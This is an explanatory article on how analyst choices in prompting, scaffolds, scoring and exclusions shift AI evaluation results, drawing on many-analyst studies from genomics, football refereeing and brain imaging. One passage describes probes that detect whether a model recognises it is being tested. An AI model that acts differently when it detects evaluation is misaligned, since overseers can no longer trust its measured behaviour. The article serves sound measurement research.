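# How much evaluation results depend on the analyst rather than the model

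## Separating the analyst's effect from the model's

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. They usually see a single number, such as 42% of tasks solved, next to the model's name. But that number also depends on the people who ran the evaluation, who worded the instructions, chose the software, set the marking rules and decided which runs to count. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model on the same tasks and report different results without either making a mistake.

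An analyst choice is any decision about running, scoring or analysing an evaluation that competent people could make differently. An analyst is any person, team or AI agent that makes such decisions, but never the model under test. Few settled conventions limit these choices. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released for comment in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

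### One evaluation, from task to headline number

The following evaluation and its figures are invented, but many real evaluations have a similar structure. A team wants to know how well a model can break into computer systems. It has 100 tasks, each a small simulated network with a planted weakness and a secret string of characters that only a successful intruder should be able to read. The model attempts each task five times, which produces 500 logs, each a full record of what the model wrote and did in one attempt.

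Before the first run, the team has to write a prompt that tells the model what to do. It also picks a scaffold (some sources call it a harness), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. It sets a token budget, which caps how much text the model can process in one attempt, and allows five attempts, though it could have chosen one or fifty. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the prompting, tools, budget and tuning that bring out what a model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, adds less obvious settings, including how much the model reasons before it answers, whether its safeguards are on, and which company's servers it runs on. The choice of server matters because the same model can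 have materially different capabilities with different providers.

The analyst next has to score the runs. A parser, here a short program that searches each final answer for the secret string, finds it in 210 of the 500 runs. In 12 of those 210, the model never broke in but found the string in a solution file that someone had left on the machine. Whether those runs count as successes depends on the rubric, the written criteria for marking. Few teams will read 500 long logs by hand, so most use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels another model's output. The analyst then also chooses the judge and the wording of its instructions.

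Last, the team analyses the logs. In 40 runs, the simulated network crashed before the model could do anything. One analyst counts these runs as failures because the model did not get into the network, while another excludes them because the model never had a chance to try.

| | Crashed runs count as failures | Crashed runs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| String found by any route | 210/500 = 42.0% | 210/460 = 45.7% |
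| Leftover file does not count | 198/500 = 39.6% | 198/460 = 43.0% |

If the developer's policy requires extra safeguards at 45%, only one of these four defensible analyses triggers them, although all four use the same logs. Another analyst might report pass@5, the share of tasks that the model solved in at least one of its five attempts. If the model did so on 61 of the 100 tasks, the headline number would be 61%. The analyst must also choose a statistical model for the margin of error. Readers of the headline number rarely see much of the pipeline, the whole chain of software and settings with which a team runs and scores an evaluation.

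The gap between 42% and 61% differs in kind from the gaps inside the table, because 42% estimates how often a single attempt succeeds and 61% estimates how often at least one of five does. Statisticians call the exact quantity an analysis aims to estimate its estimand, so the two figures have different estimands. Other mismatches are harder to see. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. An interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions were included in the test. Some pairs of models differ significantly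 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So one team can report a clear winner and another can report no clear difference, and both can be right because they are estimating different quantities.

### What a many-analyst study holds fixed

A many-analyst study gives independent teams the same question and the same data and lets each team choose its own analysis. Because the data are the same, any differences between the answers must come from the teams. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, describe an unplanned example from medicine. Two articles in the journal *Surgery* used the same dataset to study whether a retrieval bag reduces infections after keyhole removal of the appendix. The articles differed in which patients they included, how they measured outcomes and which other variables they adjusted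 for. One reported that the bag reduced infections and the other that it did not. Two analyses were enough to show that the conclusion depended on the analysts' choices, but measuring how much results vary takes many more teams.

Replication in the usual sense doesn't isolate the analyst's effect. A replicator collects new data, so a changed result may come from the new sample, changed conditions or a changed analysis, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which. Rerunning the original team's code on the original data checks that the code produces the reported number, but that number can still rest on a choice that most other analysts would have made differently. Aczel and colleagues recommend that the organisers do this check on every team's submission. In a multiverse analysis, one team computes the result under every combination of a listed set of defensible choices. This needs no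 other teams, but it covers only the choices that the team thought to list.

Organisers who give teams "the same data" on an AI model can share either finished logs or the tasks and access to the model. Teams given logs differ only in how they score and analyse them, while teams given tasks and access each produce their own logs and so also differ in elicitation. Sharing logs costs less money and isolates the effects of scoring and analysis, but it cannot reveal that one team would have got twice the performance from the model with a better scaffold.

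Either way, the basic output is the analyst spread, which is the standard deviation of results across teams or another stated measure of dispersion. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams of finance researchers estimate trends in the same trading records. They called the spread the "nonstandard error" and defined it as the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the teams' estimates. This was a good choice because on one question a single team reported a change of 74,491% a year, which pushed the standard deviation to 5,817.5 percentage points, while the interquartile range was 6.7. For a bell-shaped distribution, the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations, so figures from different studies need converting to the same measure before they are compared.

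### The decomposition

The analyst spread for one model leaves open whether comparisons between models survive a change of team. To find that out, several teams must each test several models, more than once. Every score then splits into five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + analyst effect + model-by-analyst interaction + run-to-run noise

The overall mean is the average of all scores. A model's effect is its average score across all teams minus the overall mean. An analyst's effect is a team's average score across all models minus the overall mean. It arises because some teams work harder to elicit good performance or mark more leniently, whichever model they test. Menkveld and colleagues compare this to criminal courts, where some judges pass lighter sentences than others across the board. The interaction is what remains of a team's average score for a particular model after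 subtracting the overall mean and both effects. It arises because an analyst's choices help some models more than others. Noise is the variation in scores when the same team reruns the same model with the same settings. It persists even at "temperature zero", the setting that should make a model always pick its most likely next word, partly because of how providers batch requests.

A hypothetical case shows how an analyst effect differs from an interaction. Two teams test models A and B, with enough runs that noise is negligible.

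| Percent solved | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 60 | 50 |
| Team 2 | 50 | 40 |

The overall mean is 50. Model A averages 5 points above it and Model B 5 below, while Team 1's scores average 5 above and Team 2's 5 below. Adding these effects to the mean reproduces every score exactly (for Team 1 with Model A, 50 + 5 + 5 = 60), so the interaction is zero. The teams differ by 10 points on each model, but both find that A beats B by 10. Their disagreement therefore doesn't affect a choice between the models, but it does matter to someone applying a 45% threshold, because Model B passes with Team 1's score of 50 and fails with Team 2's score of 40.

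Now change only Team 2's results.

| Percent solved | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 60 | 50 |
| Team 2 | 44 | 46 |

The overall mean is still 50 and the teams still average 55 and 45. Model A now averages 52 and Model B 48, so the model effects are plus and minus 2. For Team 1 and Model A, adding the model and team effects to the mean gives 50 + 2 + 5 = 57, but the actual score is 60. The 3-point difference is the interaction, and the other three scores are also 3 points above or below the values calculated this way. Team 1 ranks A first by 10 points, and Team 2 ranks B first by 2. With two models and two teams, the ranking flips exactly when the interaction is larger than the model effect, as it is here (3 versus 2). Correcting for each team's general leniency would not change the rankings, because it subtracts 5 from all of Team 1's scores and adds 5 to all of Team 2's.

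Squaring each part and adding over the four cells turns these effects into shares of the total variation. In the first table, the model and the analyst account for 50% each. In the second, the model accounts for 10.5%, the analyst for 65.8% and the interaction for 23.7%. A large model share means that differences between reported scores mostly reflect differences between models. A large analyst share makes it unreliable to compare one team's score with another team's or with a fixed threshold, but comparisons within one team's table still hold. A large interaction share makes even comparisons within one team's table unreliable. A large noise share is the easiest problem to fix, because running more attempts reduces the noise.

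Generalizability theory, the branch of measurement theory that formalised such splits, condenses them into two ratios. Write V for the variance of each part.

reliability of a ranking = V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction) + V(noise)]

reliability of a level = V(model) / [V(model) + V(analyst) + V(interaction) + V(noise)]

The ranking formula omits the analyst term because a constant that a team adds to every model's score cancels when the team compares models. Both ratios range from 0 to 1.

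Ranking reliability and level reliability can both be very low. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a method for detecting whether a model recognises a test. The researcher records the model's internal activity on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that read like ordinary use, takes the average difference between the two sets, and scores how well that difference separates new examples. The method does not fix the wording of either set. Noël wrote 36 pairs of wordings around identical task text and applied them to four small open models of one family. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Ranking reliability was 0.018 and level reliability was 0.014, and different wordings put the four models in nearly unrelated orders. The wordings vary partly because Noël designed them to. But two published studies that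 disagreed on whether the score rises or falls with model size both reported correlations within the range that the 36 pairs produced.

Shares like these depend on the evaluation and the set of models compared. If Noël had compared models that differed enormously, the model share would have been larger with the same prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found very different splits on two benchmarks. On 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, scored by three LLM judges, the judges' general strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges over particular items added 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself but 12.4% through its interaction with the judge, so an analyst who varied the wording and looked only at the average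 would have thought it unimportant. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with no judge and an answer key that leaves the analyst less to decide. There, differences between questions in the same subject category accounted for 72.2%, and all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%.

An interaction can come from a single unusual pairing of judge and prompting strategy. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a comparison of LLM judges across languages, Gemma 27B gave lower scores than the other judges when its prompt contained no worked examples, but its scores fell within their range under the other strategies. Neither the judge nor the strategy alone explains this difference. Over the whole study, the interaction was larger than the effect of the strategy.

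Estimating the interaction requires repeated runs, because with one score per combination it can't be separated from random variation between runs. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models rate the same set of calls on several qualities, and split the variance into calls, models and a remainder that pools the two. Differences between calls accounted for 13% of the variance in ratings of integrity and 4% in a measure of how specific the language was. The rest came from differences between the rating models and from the pooled remainder.

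An interaction is also not always an error that should be removed. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that removes the interaction between judge and language, but cautions against using it where the interaction reflects real competence in a language. The same caution applies to teams. If Team 2 knows how to prompt Model B and Team 1 does not, Team 2's higher score for B relative to A may be better evidence of what B can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score every model's outputs in the same way, but allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do. Using the same prompt for every model would not remove the interaction, since that prompt may suit one model better than the others.

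In most of this AI work, one group of researchers varied the choices. Independent teams vary many choices at once, in proportions that no designer sets. That makes the decomposition by institutes in Singapore and Korea of their own joint test particularly interesting.

### Why more data need not shrink the spread

The equation has no term for the tasks because every team used the same 100. If those tasks happen to be easier than most, all the scores rise together, which raises the overall mean but doesn't change the differences between teams. Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from observing only some of the possible cases, tasks or runs, and teams that share a dataset share most of it.

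Menkveld and colleagues write team *j*'s reported estimate as X*ⱼ* = e*ⱼ* + ε*ⱼ*, where e*ⱼ* is the value that the team's chosen method would give on unlimited data and ε*ⱼ* is the sampling error. The errors correlate across teams. For example, if two researchers estimate an average and one of them first trims extreme values, a sample with unusually many high values will still push both estimates up. As the sample grows, the variance of ε*ⱼ* shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size, but the e*ⱼ* don't change. The spread between teams therefore approaches the spread of the e*ⱼ*, and more data won't bring it to zero unless the teams change their methods. In a finite sample, sampling error also adds to the observed spread, because teams that drop different cases have partly different samples and so different errors.

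The ordinary 95% confidence interval covers only ε*ⱼ*. For a score of 42% on 100 tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points and the interval extends 9.7 points either way. If the standard deviation across competent teams is 5 points, and the two sources of error are independent, their variances add. The combined standard deviation is then 7.0 points and the interval extends 13.8 points either way, so the ordinary interval understates the uncertainty by less than a third. With 2,500 tasks, the ordinary interval shrinks to 1.9 points either way, but the interval that includes the analyst's effect shrinks only to 10.0, which is about five times as wide.

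In Messing's simulations, too, conventional 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the number of test items rises. The underlying formula divides each variance by the number of things the analyst averaged over, so variance between items falls with more items, but variance between judges falls only with more judges. In Noël's data, unlimited test items would raise the ranking reliability from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited prompt wordings would raise it to 0.541. Similarly, averaging over teams divides the variance of the analyst effect by the number of teams.

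Some benchmark papers state which part of the uncertainty they leave out. *GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values that language models express, reports uncertainty intervals for the sampling of its 225 short scenarios but places variation in prompts outside its scope. It also cites Mizrahi and colleagues, who found that 15 of 25 benchmark tasks had pairs of paraphrased prompts that produced roughly opposite model rankings.

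Whether the interval should include the spread across analysts depends on the estimand. Messing notes that intervals that allow for new judges are too wide when the target is the verdict of one fixed panel, containing the true value 99 to 100% of the time instead of 95%. By the same logic, if a regulator prescribes a single pipeline and asks only for the score under it, disagreement among other pipelines is not part of that score's uncertainty. A developer who wants to state what the model can do in general has to include that disagreement.

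## From inter-laboratory trials to the first many-analyst study, to 2018

### Identical samples, different laboratories

People who follow the same procedure still get somewhat different results, and testing laboratories have a standard way to measure how much the results differ. An organiser divides one well-mixed batch of material, such as water containing lead, into identical samples and sends them to several laboratories. Each laboratory then measures its sample several times by the same written method. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published rules for such trials since at least 1981. Its *Precision of test methods* (1981) pointed out that a test result can miss the value in a purchase contract through unavoidable random error alone, in which case the result does not show that the goods are out of specification.

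The current rules, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), distinguish trueness, which is how close the average of many results comes to the accepted value, from precision, which is how close the results come to one another. Precision has two standard deviations. The repeatability standard deviation describes results that one laboratory gets when it measures the same sample again under the same conditions. The reproducibility standard deviation describes results from different laboratories, so it includes the repeat-to-repeat variation as well as the differences between laboratories. In variances:

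reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

Suppose three laboratories each measure the lead in identical water samples twice, in micrograms per litre.

| | First result | Second result | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| Laboratory 2 | 52 | 54 | 53 |
| Laboratory 3 | 46 | 48 | 47 |

In every laboratory the two results are 2 apart, which gives a variance of 2, and this is the repeatability variance. The three means have a variance of 9. Part of that is leftover noise, because the mean of two results still carries half the variance of a single one, so 1 has to come off and the between-laboratory variance is 8. The reproducibility variance is then 2 + 8 = 10. The two standard deviations are 1.4 and 3.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, two results from one laboratory will differ by less than 3.9 in 95% of cases, while two results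 from different laboratories can differ by up to 8.8. A buyer who saw only how well Laboratory 2 agreed with itself would think the measurement far more certain than it is. (A real trial needs more than three laboratories, since three give only a rough idea of the spread between them.)

Repeatability corresponds to the run-to-run noise in an AI evaluation. Between-laboratory variance corresponds to the analyst effect and the interaction combined, because a trial on a single material can't show whether a laboratory's results are high for every material or only for that one.

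ISO's basic method for inter-laboratory trials is for procedures that are already standardised and in regular use in a number of laboratories, according to the scope published by ANSI, the American standards body. It therefore measures the spread that remains after a written method has settled most of the choices. Researchers who analyse a complex dataset usually have no such method, and neither do most AI evaluators. A many-analyst study is needed to find out how far results vary while the choices are still open.

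### Thirty-six teams and a hidden answer key

Within a few years, a project led by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved from testing laboratories to testing analysts. It studied microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample at once. Companies were starting to submit microarray results to the FDA in support of new medical products, and researchers had questioned whether the results were reliable. In its first phase, which began in 2005, the MicroArray Quality Control consortium compared measurements across test sites and makes of device, and found that they agreed well. The remaining question was what analysts did with the measurements.

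In the second phase, reported in *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices* (2010), the MAQC Consortium gave six datasets to 36 volunteer teams from universities, companies and government agencies. The teams had to build models that used gene activity to predict 13 yes-or-no outcomes, called endpoints and labelled only A to M. Two endpoints were the patient's sex, which is easy to predict from gene activity, and two were labels that the organisers had assigned at random, which nothing could predict. Only the project leader knew which endpoints these were. A team that appeared to predict the random labels would have shown that its method was faulty.

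Each team explored the training data and wrote an analysis plan. At least two other participants and a group of biostatisticians from the FDA and industry reviewed every plan, but the teams could ignore their comments. The teams then built their models, nominated one for each endpoint and froze it. The consortium then tested the models on validation samples that the teams had not seen. The training sets held between 70 and 340 samples and the validation sets between 88 and 253, according to the consortium's list of datasets. The consortium assembled the two sets at different times to imitate a diagnostic test that has to work on future patients. Later the teams repeated everything with the training and validation sets swapped.

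The consortium scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if a model classifies every sample correctly, 0 if it does no better than guessing and −1 if it gets every sample wrong. Plain accuracy would have been misleading. For one endpoint in neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, 216 of the 238 training samples belonged to the same class, so a model that always predicted that class would have been 91% accurate on them.

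| What the teams had to predict | Number of endpoints | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's sex | 2 | above 0.7 |
| Liver damage in rats; oestrogen-receptor status of breast tumours | 2 | above 0.7 |
| Tumour-causing chemicals in rodents; response to breast cancer treatment; survival in two other cancers | 7 | about 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Random labels | 2 | about 0 |

When the consortium split up the variance in validation scores, the endpoint a team was working on accounted for more than 65%. No other factor reached 8%, and about 6% remained unexplained. Among the smaller shares, the interactions with the endpoint stood out, especially the one between endpoint, team and type of algorithm. This interaction resembles the one between model and analyst in an AI evaluation, if the endpoint corresponds to the model.

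The teams still differed a good deal. Among the 17 that tackled all 13 endpoints, the best team's nominated models averaged 0.532 on the validation data over the 11 endpoints that weren't random, and the worst team's averaged 0.263. The endpoint's share of the variance is large partly because the organisers deliberately included some very easy endpoints. A regulator assessing one company's test for one cancer isn't comparing endpoints, so a difference of this size between teams matters for that decision.

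Experience explained part of the gap between teams. The top teams came mainly from industry and had years of microarray experience, while those at the bottom were mostly graduate students or less experienced researchers. When the sets were swapped, three teams did badly mainly because their models failed to predict the sex of myeloma patients, one of the easiest tasks in the project. The consortium attributed this to probable operator mistakes. Some teams also drastically overestimated how well their models would do, in part because they used biased methods to choose genes and to test models on the training data.

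Even the four teams that used the same algorithm, k-nearest neighbours, got substantially different results. This algorithm gives a sample the most common label among the *k* training samples most similar to it. One team fixed *k* at 3, while another tried every odd number from 3 to 15. The standard form on which teams described their methods left out many such settings, and the consortium concluded that it is almost impossible to reconstruct all of a team's decisions afterwards.

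The comparison also turned up mistakes in the data. Nearly every model misclassified the sex of the same eight neuroblastoma patients. When the consortium checked the clinical records, it found the wrong sex recorded for three of the eight.

All of this was possible because the validation samples had known answers, so the consortium could tell a better analysis from one that was merely different. Most research questions have no known answer. If two economists disagree about the effect of a tax, they can't check their estimates against the true effect, so it is harder to tell how much of their disagreement comes from skill and how much from taste.

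### Listing the choices instead of recruiting people

The 36 MAQC-II teams tried only a fraction of the possible pipelines. Between them, they used 17 methods of summarising and normalising the raw measurements, 9 of removing differences between batches, 33 of selecting genes, 24 classification algorithms and 6 ways of validating a model on the training data. If all of these were compatible, they would make 727,056 pipelines. Exploring so many options takes fewer resources with a multiverse analysis than with many teams.

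Psychologists came to this idea because they were worried about false positives. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions a researcher makes in a study, such as when to stop collecting data, which cases to exclude and which variables to adjust for. They argued that a researcher who uses this freedom without disclosing it can present almost anything as statistically significant. When there is no effect, a test at the usual 5% threshold produces a false positive one time in twenty. A researcher who runs five independent tests and reports whichever one succeeds will then have a false positive to report 23% of the time. Different analyses of one dataset are not independent, so five of them usually raise the rate by less, but a researcher can easily try more than five. In 2016 Jelte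 Wicherts and colleagues listed 34 such decisions for psychological studies alone.

Several groups then developed methods for examining how results vary with the analyst's choices. In epidemiology, Chirag Patel and colleagues (2015) studied what they called the vibration of effects, which is how much an estimated association changes when the analyst adjusts for different sets of variables. Sara Steegen and colleagues, in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), considered the earlier step of processing raw data. Each reasonable way of processing the data produces a different dataset, so they proposed running the analysis on all of them. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed the specification curve, a way to display and test the results of many analyses at once.

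In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football data. The teams were asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards, which send a player off for the rest of the match, to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Each of the 146,028 rows describes one player and one referee, and records how many matches they met in and how many red cards the referee gave the player.

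An analyst building a multiverse first decides what all the analyses should estimate, which here is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds ratio here is the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin divided by the odds for players with very light skin. A value of 1 means no difference. If players with very light skin got a red card in 4 matches out of 1,000, an odds ratio of 1.31 would mean about 5.2 in 1,000 for players with very dark skin.

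The next step is to list the choices. The biggest is which covariates to include, meaning which other characteristics to adjust for so that the analysis compares players who are alike in those respects. Every team adjusted for the number of matches. The 29 teams used 14 other covariates between them, including the player's position, height, weight, age, club and league, and the referee's country. Each can be included or left out, which gives 2^14, or 16,384, possible sets.

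Some of these sets make no sense or duplicate others, so the analyst has to remove them. For example, one of the 14 covariates is the player's identity. A separate term for each player absorbs everything fixed about him, including his skin tone, so the effect of skin tone can't be estimated. A separate term for each club makes the league redundant, because every club plays in one league. Likewise, a separate term for each referee makes the referee's country and total number of cards redundant.

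| | Sets of covariates left |
|---|---|
| All 14 covariates, each in or out | 16,384 |
| Without a separate term for each player | 8,192 |
| Without sets that add the league to the club | 6,144 |
| Without sets that add the referee's country or card total to the referee | 3,840 |

The analyst might then allow three statistical models for the red cards (linear, logistic and Poisson regression) and three ways to handle the same player and the same referee appearing in many rows. The analyst could ignore the repetition, use clustered standard errors to account for it in the margin of error, or estimate each player's or referee's general tendency to receive or give cards. That makes 3,840 × 3 × 3 = 34,560 analyses. At one minute each, they would take a computer 24 days, which is why people with long lists of analyses often run only a random sample. The analyses would give at most 23,040 different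 odds ratios, because clustered standard errors change the margin of error but not the odds ratio.

Finally, the analyst plots the estimates from smallest to largest in a specification curve, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each one. If all the low estimates adjust for the player's club, for example, the marks for "club" cluster at the left. To test whether chance alone could produce the whole curve, the analyst can repeatedly shuffle skin tone at random among the players, recompute the curve each time, and see how often it is as far from 1 as the real one.

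A multiverse analysis is good for exposing a result that depends on one unusual choice. A 2014 study concluded that hurricanes with female names kill more people than those with male names. In *We Ran 9 Billion Regressions* (2018), John Muñoz and Cristobal Young ran thousands of plausible models on the same data and found that the original estimate was an extreme outlier. A multiverse analysis also shows which choice is responsible. This is much harder to work out from a few dozen teams' analyses, which differ in many ways at once.

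But the computer only tries what somebody thought to list, and the football teams went well beyond the list above. One of them used Tobit regression, a method for outcomes that pile up at a limit such as zero, and another a Bayesian clustering technique that only three of the analysts who answered a later survey knew well. These two teams got the second and third highest odds ratios of the 29. The lowest came from a variant of Poisson regression that makes special allowance for the many rows without a red card, which isn't on the list either. (Researchers have since begun to let AI agents propose and run the alternatives, which may lengthen such lists.)

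The other weakness is that a multiverse contains every combination once, however many or few analysts would choose it. Of the 16,384 sets of covariates, 60% contain seven or more. Only one of the 29 teams used as many as seven. The average was 2.8, and three teams used none. Position appeared in 69% of the teams' analyses, height and weight in 38% each, and three covariates in only one analysis each. So the middle of the full multiverse describes analyses that hardly anyone would run, and its width doesn't measure how much results vary between analysts. An analyst could weight the combinations by how often people choose them, but measuring those frequencies requires real teams.

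### Twenty-nine teams and the referees

Silberzahn and colleagues recruited their teams through blogs, Twitter and word of mouth. Seventy-seven researchers showed interest, and 61 stayed to the end. They came from psychology, statistics, economics, sociology, linguistics and management, and 38 of them had a doctorate. They formed 29 teams, whose leaders worked in 13 countries.

The data came from a sports statistics company and covered all 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, Germany, France and Spain in the 2012–13 season, along with all 3,147 referees those players had met in their professional careers. Two people who didn't know the research question rated skin tone on a five-point scale from photographs, which were available for 1,586 players. Their ratings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92. The red cards went back over each player's whole career, but the dataset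 gave his club and league only as they stood when the organisers obtained the data, a flaw that became important later.

Each team first worked alone, choosing a method, running its analysis and sending the organisers a structured description of what it had done. The organisers removed the results and circulated the descriptions for comment. They asked each analyst to review at least three other approaches, in random order, and to rate from 1 to 7 their confidence that each one suited the question. On average, a team got feedback from about five others. Nobody could see anyone else's odds ratio at this point, so reviewers could not object to a method because they disliked its result. The teams could then revise their analyses and submit final reports.

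After that, everyone could see the results, and the discussion continued by email. One team reported that five outlying cases strongly affected its result, so others checked theirs and found no such dependence. The leader of another team noticed that adjusting for league and club might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. Since those two variables were out of date for many of the red cards, the organisers asked the ten teams that had used them to rerun their models without them, and let each team choose which version to publish. The published results are therefore not fully independent, and both rounds of discussion should, if anything, have made them more similar.

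The final odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant effect, in every case with more red cards for darker-skinned players. The other nine (31%) found no significant effect. If only one of these teams, picked at random, had done the study, there would have been a 31% chance that it reported no significant effect.

Both of these much-quoted summaries make the teams look further apart than most of them were. The top of the range from 0.89 to 2.93 rests on two very uncertain estimates. The highest, 2.93, had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and the next highest, 2.88, had an interval from 1.03 to 11.47. The third highest was 1.71. The middle half of the teams fell between 1.21 and 1.39, an interquartile range of 0.18, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.13. One of the two teams at the median reported an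 interval from 1.09 to 1.57, which implies a standard error of about 0.12. By this measure, the spread between analysts was about as large as the sampling error that a typical team reported, which is enough to make a single team's interval too narrow.

Counting significant results is also a crude way to compare teams, because the count depends on each team's margin of error as well as its estimate.

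| Team | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | yes |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.20 to 1.21 | yes |
| 14 | 1.21 | 0.97 to 1.46 | no |
| 6 | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | no |
| 30 | 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | yes |

Teams 4 and 14 reported the same odds ratio to two decimal places, but only Team 4 counts as having found an effect. Team 4 used a simple rank correlation that treated all the rows as unrelated, which made its interval implausibly narrow, while Team 14 allowed for repeated players or referees. Team 10 also counts as having found an effect, although the effect it estimated is close to zero.

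The type of model made some difference. The median was 1.21 for the six teams that used linear models, 1.34 for the fifteen that used logistic models and 1.36 for the six that used Poisson models. But most of the variation was within these groups, and Silberzahn and colleagues looked for other explanations in the teams themselves.

Before seeing the data, team leaders rated how likely they thought it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with the odds ratios their teams later reported. By the final reports, the correlation had risen to 0.43, which looks more like analysts changing their minds in response to their results than finding what they expected. This is weak evidence, however, because there were only 29 teams. The interval around the first correlation ran from −0.25 to 0.49, so prior beliefs could still have had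 a moderate influence on the results.

Statistical expertise also explained little of the variation. The nine teams with the strongest qualifications had a median odds ratio of 1.39, against 1.30 for the others, and the spread was the same in both groups. The quality of the work, as judged by other analysts, did not explain the variation either. Teams whose methods were rated well in the round of feedback had a median of 1.31, and teams with poorer ratings had 1.28. Near the end of the project, two or three analysts who knew the technique used in each analysis well checked it for seven possible flaws, such as excluding too many cases or failing to allow properly for the number of matches. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the odds ratios (0.06).

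This result is consistent with MAQC-II, where experienced teams clearly did better, because the two projects measured different things. MAQC-II scored predictions against known outcomes, so better work got a higher score. In the football study, nobody knows the correct odds ratio, and better work could raise an estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The experts' estimates were as spread out as everyone else's, so hiring experts would not have produced agreement, but we don't know whether the experts were closer to the truth.

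Fishing for significant results, which had worried Simmons and his colleagues, can't fully explain the spread either. The teams knew that others would inspect their work, and publication didn't depend on a positive result. Silberzahn and colleagues argue that preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see the data, would not have removed the spread. It stops researchers from choosing a method because of its result, but the 29 teams would still have registered different plans.

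By the end, the analysts agreed more than their results did. In the last survey, 78% endorsed the statement that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown. They were more sceptical that biased referees were the cause, giving that explanation an average of 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 7, while unmeasured factors such as the players' own behaviour got 4.21. The data could not settle the matter, because they recorded who got red cards and not what the players had done to earn them. Many readers drew a much gloomier conclusion about the social sciences from the project, which prompted a reanalysis by Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*

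## Brain imaging and patient data analysed by many teams, 2020 to 2026

Brain scans and patient records reach analysts in a much rawer state than the finished table the football teams started with. Before a team can answer the research question, it has to decide how to clean the data, who counts as a case and how strong a signal must be to count as real. Because there are so many stages, researchers can look for the ones at which teams start to disagree.

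### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a sign of local brain activity, while a person does a task in a scanner. The images consist of small cubes called voxels. An analyst first preprocesses the images, which includes correcting for head movement, fitting each brain to a standard template and usually blurring the images slightly so that noise in neighbouring voxels averages out. A statistical model then estimates how activity in each voxel changes with some feature of the task. Finally, the analyst decides which voxels have a strong enough signal to count as active.

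Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave one fMRI dataset to 70 teams. The project is better known as NARPS (Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study). The 108 people scanned had accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. For half of them (the small-loss group), the possible losses were half the size of the possible gains, and for the rest (the equal-loss group), gains and losses covered the same range. Earlier studies had used one design or the other and disagreed about whether a possible loss lowers activity in the regions that respond to gains or raises activity in regions linked to negative emotion, such as the amygdala. The teams tested nine hypotheses, each of which predicted a change in one region in response to either gains or losses.

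The organisers recruited mainly through social media. Ninety-seven teams registered and 70 finished, with 180 members, including 62 principal investigators. All but one team had published fMRI research before. Teams had up to 100 days and could start from the raw images or from a version the organisers had preprocessed. The organisers told them to work as they would in their own laboratory and to answer yes or no to each hypothesis by their own criteria. The main restriction was that answers had to come from a whole-brain analysis corrected for the number of voxels tested. With more than 100,000 voxels, an uncorrected 5% threshold would mark over 5,000 as active by chance. Team members signed an agreement not to discuss their results with anyone until the end.

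No two teams used the same pipeline. The table gives their answers, along with two sets of forecasts from prediction markets.

| | Predicted activity | Teams answering yes | Forecast by team members | Forecast by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefrontal cortex rises with gains, small-loss group | 37.1% | 81.4% | 72.7% |
| 2 | Prefrontal cortex rises with gains, equal-loss group | 21.4% | 75.3% | 73.0% |
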